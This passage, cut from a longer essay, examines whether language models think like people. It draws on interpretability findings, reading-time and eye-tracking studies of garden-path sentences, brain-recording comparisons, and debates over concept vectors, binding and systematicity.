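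A later Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), is about a task that is purely next-token prediction. Some documents have lines of a fixed width, and a line break is a token. To predict it, the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and check whether the next word will fit. If lines are 60 characters wide and the current one has 55, an eight-letter word has to go on the next line. The model receives each token as a number, not as a string of letters, so it must also have learned how many characters each token contains.

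The researchers found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Scott Alexander gives a rough explanation of why on Astral Codex Ten. A separate dimension for every possible count would take about 100 dimensions for a 100-character line, and a single straight scale would be too coarse, so a curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. To compare the count with the width of the line, the model in effect rotates one curve against another. Alexander argues that, even on a pure prediction task, this process looks nothing like noting that one token often follows another.

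These results only partly meet Bender's demand for a theory of how models produce right answers. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rest of what the model does could be more orderly or much messier than the cases they understood.

### Marks of the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) has the best-known evidence that the prediction objective still matters after training, even if training leaves open which procedure the model uses. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it.) McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

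One of their tests used a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". To decode a message, you move each letter 13 places again, and the procedure is the same whether the result is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence, and 13% when it was a low-probability one.

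GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. People on the internet have long used the 13-place shift to hide spoilers and punchlines, and GPT-4 did much worse on rarer shifts that take no more steps. It was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, shows how such errors could arise. Suppose a model decodes letters unreliably, so that the coded letters favour the correct but unusual sentence over a similar, more ordinary one by only 20 to 1. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common in text, combining the two odds makes it 5 times as probable as the correct one. Perfect decoding would rule out the wrong sentence, however common it was. On this account, the bias towards likely text matters most where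 the model's procedure for the task is weak. A person reading bad handwriting relies on expectation in much the same way.

In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model with extensive training to reason in a chain of thought before answering. It did far better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But on the cipher its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable, and it wrote longer chains of thought when the answer was improbable. If o1 had simply been shifting letters, an improbable sentence would have taken no more work than a probable one of the same length.

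GPT-4 and o1 are several generations old, so these percentages are out of date. A current model can also write and run a short program that decodes any shift perfectly. That would remove the effect from its answers, though not necessarily from the network.

Familiar wording can also influence a model's answers. In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash that kills the father, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues describe models that still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died. People make related mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. So the riddle is evidence that training on common text affects a model's answers, but not that this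 effect is foreign to human thought.

McCoy and colleagues predicted this pattern of errors from the training objective before they ran their tests. The objective is a good guide to where a model's mistakes will cluster, particularly on rare tasks and improbable answers. But it reveals little about the procedure behind the answers, which in these cases ranged from rote memory to rotations around a circle. The "just" argument is therefore wrong, because it depends on the objective determining the procedure.

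## How people predict words, and what else they do

Some defenders of language models reply that people are next-word predictors too. They are partly right, since people anticipate words all the time. But to show that models and people think in the same kind of way, they would also need evidence that people predict by a similar procedure, and that prediction accounts for most of what people do when they read, speak and reason.

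### The case for people as predictors

Shannon designed his 1951 guessing game to measure how well people predict text. One player guessed 79 of 102 letters and spaces correctly on the first try. Shannon calculated that a letter of English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits of surprisal for someone who has seen the previous 100 letters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits.

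In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman proposed that prediction could also teach a learner the structure of a language. Elman's small neural network read one word at a time and kept a copy of its previous internal state as a memory of earlier words. It learned to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, built from a vocabulary of 29. Each word was an arbitrary code that contained no information about its meaning or part of speech. Yet when Elman grouped the network's internal vectors by similarity, nouns separated from verbs, and the nouns divided further into living and nonliving things. So a learner can pick up such categories by predicting words, though the experiment doesn't show whether children do.

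Neuroscientists who favour predictive processing think the whole brain makes predictions, and that at every stage of perception it compares the input it predicted with the signal that arrives. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* applies this theory to language, with levels that run from sounds at the bottom, through syllables, words and phrases, to meaning at the top. Suppose a listener hears "The capital of France is". The higher levels predict "Paris", so the lower levels predict a "p". If an "l" arrives instead, the mismatch (the prediction error) travels upwards and the listener starts to expect "London" or "Lyon".

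A language model's prediction errors serve only to adjust its weights during training. When a chatbot later processes a user's question, no program compares the model's prediction for each token with the actual token, although the model's layers could in principle compute something similar.

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz makes a stronger claim about language in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026). He argues that language models have revealed that the words so far in human language contain enough structure to generate the next ones, without any contact with the things the words are about. He thinks language works this way in people too. To illustrate, he imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets in an unknown script, and an algorithm that derives the right-hand side of each tablet from the left.

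Barenholtz varies in how literally he means this. In a reply to readers of his newsletter, he wrote that "human language is also an LLM", existing alongside a feeling, animal intelligence. He is more cautious in the essay, where he denies that the brain is literally a language model and proposes only that it may exploit the same predictive structure (quoted in Bishop and Cowley, 2026, *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*).

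He mainly argues that next-word prediction is enough to produce fluent language, so it would be odd if people used a completely different mechanism. But people don't necessarily use a method just because it would be enough. Pupils multiply whole numbers by the column method, although repeated addition would also work. Bishop and Cowley, who are sympathetic to his view, locate the predictive structure in the accumulated record of what people have said. They doubt that this structure could explain even why someone says "boo" to a goose, which a person does in a particular situation and for a reason.

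The philosopher Robert Long, in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, objects that even if the brain does nothing but predict, people predict different things from language models. People predict movements, sensations and the state of their own bodies. For example, someone who lifts an empty kettle expecting it to be full will jerk it upwards, and that expectation need not involve words. Long still thinks that models might share some human traits.

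This is a good answer to the claim that people only predict the next word. It doesn't show that people and models use different methods, because two systems can use the same method to predict different things. To compare methods, researchers need a task that both people and models perform, and they have studied reading the most.

### Predicting too well

Psychologists traditionally measured people's predictions with the cloze task, in which participants complete a sentence such as "I purchased a". The share of participants who give a word serves as its probability. The task can measure the probability of a fairly likely word such as "banana", but researchers would need millions of participants to measure that of an unlikely one such as "cassowary". Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe how researchers used language models to estimate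 the missing probabilities and checked the estimates against reading times.

To test how well a language model's surprisal predicts reading times, researchers first estimate how long people will spend on each word from its length, frequency and position in the sentence. Then they add the model's surprisal and measure how much the estimate improves. In early studies, models that predicted text better also improved the estimates more. From about 2022, studies of larger models found that past a certain point, the better a model predicts text, the less its surprisal improves the estimates. Models now predict the next word much better than people do.

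Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model can assign a high probability to "Tupelo", but many readers never knew where he was born or have forgotten. Models also have access to the full current text. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People predict those words less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

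People also mix up words they have just read. Some accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because they connect "is" with "table". Barenholtz cites such errors as evidence that people generate language as a sequential predictor would, but transformers make them much less often than people do.

The differences so far could be ones of degree. Researchers have brought models' surprisal closer to human reading times by training the models on less text, limiting them to the last few words, or making attention favour recent words. If people differed from models only in having weaker memory, a model with a weak enough memory would match human reading times.

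Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, explain the reversal another way. They compared reading times with simple counts of words and word sequences in text collections of up to trillions of tokens. The best predictors were how common a word is overall and how often it follows the word before it. Counts of sequences of three or more words did worse as the sequences got longer. They also followed a family of language models through training. The models' predictions matched reading times best at about the stage when they most resembled these simple counts, and less well as the models learned subtler patterns.

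Timing may be the reason. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs at least 110 of those to prepare the next eye movement. It must often move the eyes on before it has worked out how the latest words fit together. If so, the time spent on a word mostly reflects a fast, shallow kind of prediction, and a mismatch between reading times and a powerful model's predictions is only weak evidence of how people understand the sentence. Other experiments show that the wider context can matter, and Michaelov and Levy don't claim that readers ignore it.

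Agreement between a model and people is also limited evidence that they predict words in the same way. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' predictions with the endings people had supplied for 3,085 unfinished sentences. For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", for example, the most common ending was "sour". The best model reached a correlation of only 0.45 with people's choices, while two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, correlated with each other at 0.92. Yet when the researchers read off a provisional prediction at every layer, the likely words gained probability gradually in Pythia and changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2. If two transformers can reach nearly the same probabilities through different processes, a match between a transformer and a person is weak evidence that they share one.

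### When readers go back

Some sentences, which psychologists call garden-path sentences, mislead the reader at first. An example is "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." Most people first take "the dog" to be what the hiker found. When they reach "was", which needs a subject, they have to reinterpret the sentence to be about what the hiker learned. Inserting "that" after "found" removes the difficulty.

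According to surprisal theory, how hard a word is to process depends only on how unexpected it is. Readers slow down at "was" after "The hiker found the dog" only because "was" is improbable there. On a rival view, readers also notice that the structure they have built doesn't work and repair it, which takes additional effort. Sentences like this, called garden paths, are a good test of whether prediction is enough, although Barenholtz counts them as evidence for prediction.

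Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, ran a large-scale test. They recorded the eye movements of 368 native English speakers who read six kinds of difficult sentence, each with a closely matched control:

| Source of difficulty | Difficult version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| "sent" looks like the main verb | The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation | The suspect who was sent the file deserves… |
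| "the file" looks like what the suspect changed | Because the suspect changed the file deserves… | Because the suspect changed, the file deserves… |
| "the file" looks like what the suspect showed | The suspect showed the file deserves… | The suspect showed that the file deserves… |
| The clause puts its object first | The bus driver who the kids followed | The bus driver who followed the kids |
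| "who is" belongs to the more distant noun | the chauffeur of the CEOs who is reckless | the chauffeurs of the CEO who is reckless |
| The verb does not agree with its subject | the schedules deserves | the schedules deserve |

The hiker sentence has the same structure as the third example. The first three examples are the classic garden-path sentences, and they gave the clearest results.

Earlier experiments mostly used self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each word. Eye tracking separates kinds of slowdown that key-press times combine. One of the four measures was forward reading time, or how long the eyes rested on a word at the first visit if they then moved right. The other three covered visits that ended with a jump back to earlier text: how often this happened, how long the eyes rested on the word before jumping, and how long it took to get past the word, including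 all the rereading.

The researchers then calculated what surprisal theory predicts, using 409 sets of surprisal values from many models. The participants had also read 40 ordinary sentences from news and fiction. For each set of values, the researchers used these sentences to estimate how much reading time increased per extra bit of surprisal, then applied that rate to the difficult sentences. If surprisal alone explains the extra reading time, the rate should be the same for both kinds of sentence.

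For each of the three classic garden paths, the table below gives the average extra difficulty of the misleading version at the word that reveals the structure ("was" in the hiker sentence) and at the word after it. Each model figure is the prediction closest to the readers' result.

| Measure | Readers, revealing word | Model | Readers, next word | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
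| Frequency of going back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time to get past the word, with rereading | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal accounted for most of the slowdown when readers kept going, but almost none of it when they went back. Readers also rested 51 milliseconds longer on a word before going back, while the models predicted six at most. The results were similar for the clauses about the bus driver. Forward reading slowed by 17 milliseconds at "the", close to the 14 that GPT-2's surprisal predicted. But readers went back from "kids" 154% more often in the harder version, and no model predicted an increase of more than 24%.

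No single curve that converts surprisal into reading time can fit both ordinary and garden-path sentences, even one that rises more steeply at high surprisal. Timkey and colleagues compared words from the two kinds of sentence that had the same surprisal. For words of between 12 and 15 bits, readers who went back took about 800 milliseconds to get past the difficult part in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. If reading time instead rises in a straight line with surprisal, explaining even a cautious estimate of the rereading time would require a gap of about 34 bits between the two versions of a sentence. The highest surprisal of any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits, according to the model they used for this calculation.

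The result for forward reading is less precise, because the true slowdown at the revealing word could be anywhere from 6 to 27 milliseconds. In one construction, surprisal also predicted only a third of the forward slowdown at the following word. The largest model tested had 12 billion weights, far fewer than current models have. But among the models tested, larger ones did worse, so a newer model would be unlikely to close the gap between the predicted and actual slowdown.

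Memory might still be the culprit, if models keep several readings of a sentence open while people settle on one. The probability of a word $w$ is an average over the possible structures $s$ of the sentence so far, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(w)=\sum_s P(w\mid s)\,P(s)$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 95% to the structure in which the hiker found a dog, and 5% to the correct structure. The probability of "was" is 0.0001 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The weighted average is about 0.005, or 7.6 bits of surprisal. For a reader who had dropped the correct structure, the surprisal would be 13.3 bits.

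Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested this idea in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, using models that build explicit sentence structures and keep between one and 1,000 of them at a time. Keeping only two to ten raised the predicted difficulty, but not nearly enough. Even when they forced the models to consider only the wrong reading, the predictions fell far short of readers' self-paced times. The toy numbers suggest why the models' memory for alternatives can't explain the gap. In an earlier experiment, each bit of GPT-2's surprisal added only about two milliseconds, so the extra 5.7 bits would add about 11, while readers of the hardest construction took over 300 milliseconds longer.

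The best evidence on the other side comes from Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisal would match people's reading times on garden-path sentences. Before this training, the smallest version captured 7% to 19% of the slowdown at the word after the one that reveals the correct reading. Afterwards it captured 73% to 83%, on new sentences with different key words, and it also predicted reading times in ordinary stories better. So a model can be trained to produce word probabilities that account for most of the effect.

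But those probabilities came from training the model on the same slowdowns they were supposed to explain, and that training made the model worse at predicting text (by about 0.6 bits a word on one set of stories). Yoshida and colleagues themselves worry that surprisal theory could become impossible to refute if researchers are allowed to adjust models this way. They also used self-paced reading times, so their result doesn't bear on the split between moving on and going back.

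The simplest reading is that people predict words and also do something else when a prediction goes badly wrong. Timkey, Huang and colleagues think the extra work is probably a repair of the sentence's structure, although it could also be competition between two readings or trouble retrieving earlier words from memory. A transformer has no direct counterpart to going back, because the mask prevents the vector at "found" from changing when "was" arrives. Any correction has to happen at later positions. A model that writes a chain of thought can restate the sentence and analyse it again, which is closer to rereading, but the surprisal values in these experiments came from single predictions.

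### Matching models to brains

Eye movements are only indirect evidence of what the brain is doing, so researchers have also compared models with brain recordings. They give a model the same text a person reads or hears, and take the vectors from one of its layers. They use part of the text to fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded brain activity from the vectors, then test how well the formula works on the rest.

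Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in this way in 2021. In some datasets, the best model predicted almost all the brain activity that was consistent enough to predict. Models that were better at next-word prediction also matched the brain better, while skill at other language tasks was not linked to a better match. The researchers concluded that prediction helps shape the brain's language system.

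In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported on nine epilepsy patients who listened to a podcast while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, they found activity related to the next word before the speaker said it, and a response afterwards that depended on how unexpected the word was. Their later paper in *Nature Communications* compared a model's layers with the timing of brain activity. In language areas such as Broca's area, the earlier layers best matched activity soon after a word and the deeper layers matched later activity. This suggests that some of the information appears in the same order in the model and the brain.

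Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, give reasons for caution. They took existing brain scans of 102 people reading Dutch sentences and compared them with 36 transformer designs at many stages of training. In general, the better a network predicted words, the better it matched the brain. But the very best predictors matched less well than slightly weaker ones, as happened with reading times. Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, also matched the brain better than chance. Their average correlation with the scans was 0.019, compared with 0.048 for a trained network. (These numbers are low because single scans are noisy. Predicting one person's scan from everyone else's gave only 0.060.)

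Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argued in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that a good match between a language model and the brain may come from shared features of language rather than from shared prediction. To predict words, a model has to track features such as word class, topic and position in the sentence. A brain that understands speech has to track many of the same features, whether or not it uses them to predict words. Antonello and Huth found that the features that matched the brain best also tended to be useful for many other language tasks, and that the layers of a model that best predicted upcoming words were not the ones that best matched the brain.

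For example, Caucheteux and King found that the vectors from their language model also predicted activity in the early visual cortex, which processes edges and shapes. They think this is because the vectors contain information, such as a word's position in the sentence, that correlates with what appears on the screen. The visual cortex doesn't have to work like a language model for this to happen. Testing only whether a model predicts brain activity can also miss features that only the model has. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar found that vision models predicted brain cells' activity better than the cells predicted the models' activity.

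The brain studies are good evidence that models and people extract some of the same information from language, but much weaker evidence of strong equivalence. Two systems can both register that "dog" is a noun and then use that fact in different ways, and a linear formula would match one to the other just as well as if they used it in the same way.

### Thinking outside the language network

Even if a language model perfectly matched the part of the brain that processes language, it might not match the parts people use to reason. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed evidence that people do most of their reasoning outside the language network, a set of areas mainly on the left side of the brain. These areas respond strongly when people read or listen, but hardly at all when they do arithmetic,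 solve logic puzzles or work out what a computer program does. Some people with severe damage to the network can barely speak or understand a sentence, yet can still do sums, play chess and reason about causes.

If so, a model could closely resemble the brain's language network without resembling human thought. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew a related distinction between formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, and functional competence, which is using the language to do things in the world. Functional competence also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. They judged the models of the time very good at the first and patchy at the second. Models have since improved enormously at mathematics and other reasoning, so the gap is much smaller. But better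 answers from a model that resembles the language network don't show that it also resembles the brain areas people use to reason.

Most of these patients with brain damage had used language for decades before their injury, so their cases show that an adult can reason without much language, but not that a child could learn to reason equally well without it. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, suggest that language may be a key ingredient in creating human-like intelligence. If so, a system that learned from language might acquire more than skill with words.

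A model's inner layers don't have to do only what the brain's language network does, because nothing in a transformer's design reserves them for grammar and word meanings. Othello-GPT used them to compute the state of a board, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used them to add numbers, which people do largely outside the language network. The same layers might handle both language and other tasks, or some parts of a model might specialise, as areas of the brain do. To find out whether a model reasons as people do, researchers would have to compare it with the brain areas that are active in reasoning while the model and a person solve the same problem.

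## Embeddings compared with human concepts and structured thoughts

Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines concepts as the recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly can use the same concept of birds to think that birds sing. A language model has embeddings, which are vectors, or lists of numbers. Some cognitive scientists believe that human concepts are vectors too. A list of 7,168 numbers looks nothing like a thought about birds, but this doesn't rule out their view, because people can't tell by introspection what format their own concepts have. If they are right, a model's use of vectors is no evidence that it thinks in a different kind of way.

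### A network that learned two family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave an early demonstration of how a network could learn such vectors. He trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The trees had the same shape, so everyone in one had a counterpart in the other. Together they contained 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are.

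The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to output the names that completed the fact. Each person was represented at the input by a single active unit out of 24, so the input made no two people more similar than any other two. These units fed into six others, whose activity served as the person's embedding. Hinton ran backpropagation for 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts and kept the other four for testing.

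After training, some of the six numbers were easy to interpret. One separated the English from the Italians. Another gave the person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and another gave the branch of the family. Hinton had not supplied any of these categories. They were useful because they allowed the network to infer features of the answer from features of the question. For example, if a woman belongs to the oldest generation, so does her husband. None of the six numbers recorded a person's sex, probably because the relationship already settles the sex of the answer. (Colin's aunts are women whoever Colin is.)

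Most of the numbers in each person's embedding did not depend on nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar embeddings. What the network learned about one family therefore carried over to the other. It answered all four test questions correctly in one run and three of the four in another. The test was tiny, but a program that only counted which names appeared together in training would have failed it, because the person in each question had never appeared there with the correct answer.

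Hinton has since said that the network was meant as a theory of how people learn what words mean. In remarks reported by R&D World, Hinton argued that people understand language "in much the same way as these large language models", and that researchers who favoured symbolic rules could never make their theory work. The failure of a rival theory gives some support to Hinton's, but the network would have been useful engineering even if people learned words quite differently. In 1986 Hinton considered backpropagation highly implausible as a model of learning in real brains, partly because it uses every connection backwards. So any resemblance between people and the network is probably in the features they learn rather than in how they learn them.

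### Concepts as points in a space

In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) propose that each human concept is a point in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions.

Some of their evidence is about similarity. The psychologist Roger Shepard developed a method that takes people's ratings of how similar pairs of things are and plots the things as points, with similar ones close together. Ratings of pairs of colours produce the colour wheel, although the raters only compared two colours at a time. Distances can also explain why some members of a category seem more typical than others. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a goose is, which makes sense if the vector for "robin" is closer to the one for "bird". People also treat some even numbers as more typical than others, though the definition of an even number doesn't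 allow for degrees.

On this view, a vector has no meaning by itself. Piantadosi and colleagues compare it to a fraction that a computer program stores as a pair of whole numbers, such as (1, 2) for 1/2 and (1, 3) for 1/3. To add (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the program calculates (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*), so adding 1/2 and 1/3 gives (5, 6), or 5/6. The 1 in (1, 2) is a numerator only because of what the program does with it.

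The fraction example also points to a weakness in the argument that people and models think alike because both use vectors. With suitable operations, vectors can support any computation, so two systems could both use them and have no procedure in common. Piantadosi and colleagues place their proposal at Marr's algorithmic level, which is the right level for describing a mode of reasoning, but an algorithm consists of steps as well as representations. If human concepts are vectors, the argument that embeddings are the wrong format for thought fails, but it is still an open question whether people and models do the same things with their vectors.

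### Where simple geometry fails

The most obvious way to compare two vectors is to measure the distance between them, but human judgments of similarity don't behave like distances. Distance is the same in both directions, whereas in 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people judged North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea.

Tversky's explanation was that people compare features. Shared features raise the similarity of *a* to *b*, and features that only one of them has lower it:

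$$s(a,b)=\text{shared}-\alpha\,(\text{only in }a)-\beta\,(\text{only in }b)$$

If people pay more attention to the thing they are asked about, α is larger than β. Suppose North Korea and China share three features, North Korea has one that China lacks, and China, which most people know more about, has five that North Korea lacks. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 4 − 0.2 = −1.2.

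This is a good objection to any theory that treats similarity as distance between fixed points. It is much weaker against a transformer, because attention compares one token's query with another's key instead of measuring distance, and queries and keys come from different matrices. Suppose North Korea's vector is (1, 0) and China's is (1, 2), each vector is its own key, and the query for any vector (*x*, *y*) is (*x*, *x* + *y*). North Korea's query is then (1, 1), and its dot product with China's key is 3. China's query is (1, 3), and its dot product with North Korea's key is 1. So a transformer can treat a relation differently in each direction, though this doesn't show that it reproduces the asymmetries found in people.

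Some evidence suggests that models represent one-way relations that a simple comparison of vectors would miss. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied 201 mathematical concepts in models from the DeepSeek family. Many such concepts include others in one direction only, just as every square is a rectangle but not every rectangle is a square. For each concept, Gangloff averaged a model's internal vectors over dozens of texts about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The resulting vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related but not which one included the other. Yet a probe on the model's internal vectors could detect whether a particular object was an instance of a particular structure, so the model did have information about the direction. Gangloff traced the loss to how the concept vectors were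 defined. A different average, taken over the model's vectors at the word naming the object in questions about particular objects, did reflect which objects belonged to which structures.

Gangloff also ran the tests on simple word statistics from the same texts. These captured how closely concepts were related as well as the averaged vectors did, or better, but they failed on the question of which objects were instances of which structures. So the closeness of two averaged vectors may reflect little more than shared vocabulary, while the model as a whole represents something that word counts don't. (As with Othello-GPT, a successful probe doesn't by itself show that the model uses the information.)

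Analogies are another test of simple geometry. Long before language models, psychologists proposed completing "*A* is to *B* as *C* is to what?" by calculating *C* + *B* − *A*. Suppose one number stands for being royal and another for being female, so that "man" is (0, 0), "woman" is (0, 1) and "king" is (1, 0). Then "king" plus "woman" minus "man" is (1, 1), a royal female, or "queen". Embeddings learned from text follow this rule fairly well for some relations, such as the one between "car" and "cars".

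In 2020 Joshua Peterson, Dawn Chen and Thomas Griffiths compared the rule with a large collection of human analogies. They found that it fitted some kinds of relation better than others, and that in some respects a method that ignored the relation and just picked a similar word was closer to people's answers. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that other geometric comparisons fit human analogies better than the rule does. But the rule describes arithmetic on static embeddings, and a transformer can complete an analogy without using it. A version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy test, though these tests again measured only its answers, not how it produced them.

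Static embeddings also differ from human concepts in how they group things. In 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues compared the embeddings of many language models with classic data on how people sort items into categories such as birds and furniture. The models' broad categories agreed with people's, but the models captured finer distinctions, such as which birds are the most typical, less well. The models' groupings were also more efficient by a statistical measure, while people's categories kept more detail than is optimal by that measure. The researchers concluded that models compress more aggressively than people do. Since the study relied largely on embeddings of single words, it is better evidence about a model's initial representation of a word than about how later layers represent that word in a sentence.

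### Who bit whom

People also combine concepts into structured thoughts. "Dog bit man" and "man bit dog" use the same three concepts, and a system that can't tell the two thoughts apart can't reason about either event.

Simply adding word vectors doesn't preserve the difference between "dog bit man" and "man bit dog". If "dog" is (1, 0), "man" is (0, 1) and "bit" is (1, 1), both sentences add up to (2, 2), because order doesn't affect a sum. A system therefore needs some form of binding, which attaches each noun to its role as either the agent, who bites, or the patient, who is bitten.

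One way to bind them is to give the roles vectors too, with (1, 0) for the agent and (0, 1) for the patient. Multiply each number in a noun's vector by each number in its role's vector, and arrange the products in a grid with a row for each number of the noun and a column for each number of the role. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the sums are:

$$\text{dog bit man}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{man bit dog}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

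The two sentences now have different representations, which make it easy to tell who did what. The left column is the agent's vector and the right column is the patient's. The left column is (1, 0), the dog, in the first matrix and (0, 1), the man, in the second.

These grids grow quickly when the vectors are long. A more compact method multiplies the first number of one vector by the first number of the other, the second by the second, and so on, which gives a vector of the original length. To encode the birthplaces of American presidents, for example, Piantadosi and colleagues multiply "Virginia" by "George Washington" in this way, multiply "Texas" by "Lyndon Johnson", and add the results. Dividing the total by "Lyndon Johnson" gives "Texas" plus some noise. The noise doesn't resemble any known vector if the original vectors are long and random.

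Hinton's network, however, could apply what it knew about one family to the other only because similar people had similar embeddings, and random vectors lack such similarities. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully reconciled the two requirements. They suggest the brain might transform the same concept vector differently for different tasks.

Hinton had described another method, which uses a separate group of units for each role. John then has one pattern of activity as the person who hits Mary and a quite different one as the person Mary divorces. This makes it easy to retrieve facts about John as an agent, but the network needs some way to link both patterns to the same John.

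### The argument from systematic thought

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this kind of difficulty into a general argument against neural networks as models of the mind. They started from the fact that human thought is systematic. In Millière and Buckner's example, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". The usual explanation is compositionality, meaning that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Compositionality also explains how people can understand an unlimited number of new sentences.

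In a classical symbol system, such as an ordinary computer program for logic, "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" contain the same three symbols in different positions. The same rule works for both, so a system with that rule can't understand only one of them. An untrained neural network has no such symbols or rules built in, so it could in principle learn to handle "Jerry loves Paul" and fail on "Paul loves Jerry".

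Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network is either unsystematic, which makes it a poor model of human thought, or systematic, in which case it merely implements a classical symbol system. In the second case, they thought, we could learn no more about thinking from the network than we could learn about multiplication from a calculator's circuits.

The dilemma also allows for a likeness between language models and people. If Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that human thought is a classical symbol system, a language model that implemented one would have something very important in common with people, even though it was made of vectors. A model would differ in kind only if it lacked such a system and no further training could provide one.

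Researchers have looked for failures of systematicity by training models on artificial languages, since it is hard to tell what a model trained on the internet has already seen. If the word "hedgehog" appears in a model's training data only as the subject of a sentence, using it correctly as an object tests lexical generalisation, because the word is in a new place but the sentence pattern is familiar. Standard transformers do this almost perfectly. Structural generalisation requires a new sentence pattern. For example, a model trained on sentences where phrases like "on the mat" are attached only to objects, as in "She saw the cat on the mat", might have to interpret "The cat on the mat slept". In early tests, transformers failed almost completely at this and at handling longer chains of such phrases than those in their training data.

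In 2024 another group traced many of these failures to accidental features of the test, such as a sentence pattern that always occurred at the same position in the training examples. When they rewrote the training data to remove these features without changing the meanings, standard transformers did much better. The failures are therefore weaker evidence for Fodor and Pylyshyn than they first seemed, because they don't show that a transformer is unable to generalise in this way.

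In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own rules, so that it would learn to work out a new language from a few examples. For instance, if "dax" means a red dot, "lug" means a blue dot and "dax fep" means three red dots, someone who has worked out the rule will interpret "lug fep" as three blue dots. On new tasks of this sort, the trained network was as accurate as people and made some of the same characteristic errors.

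Critics replied that the network's success was brittle. It failed on trivial variations of patterns it had learned, its accuracy depended on arbitrary details such as which label went with which meaning, and it couldn't handle more repetitions than its training included. Millière and Buckner note that some of the disagreement is about the standard. Any exception is a failure by the standard of an ideal symbol system, but people aren't perfectly systematic either. People are the right standard for a comparison with human thought. Even so, an adult who understands "three times" has no trouble with "nine times", so the network's failure with extra repetitions is still a difference from people, even though both make errors.

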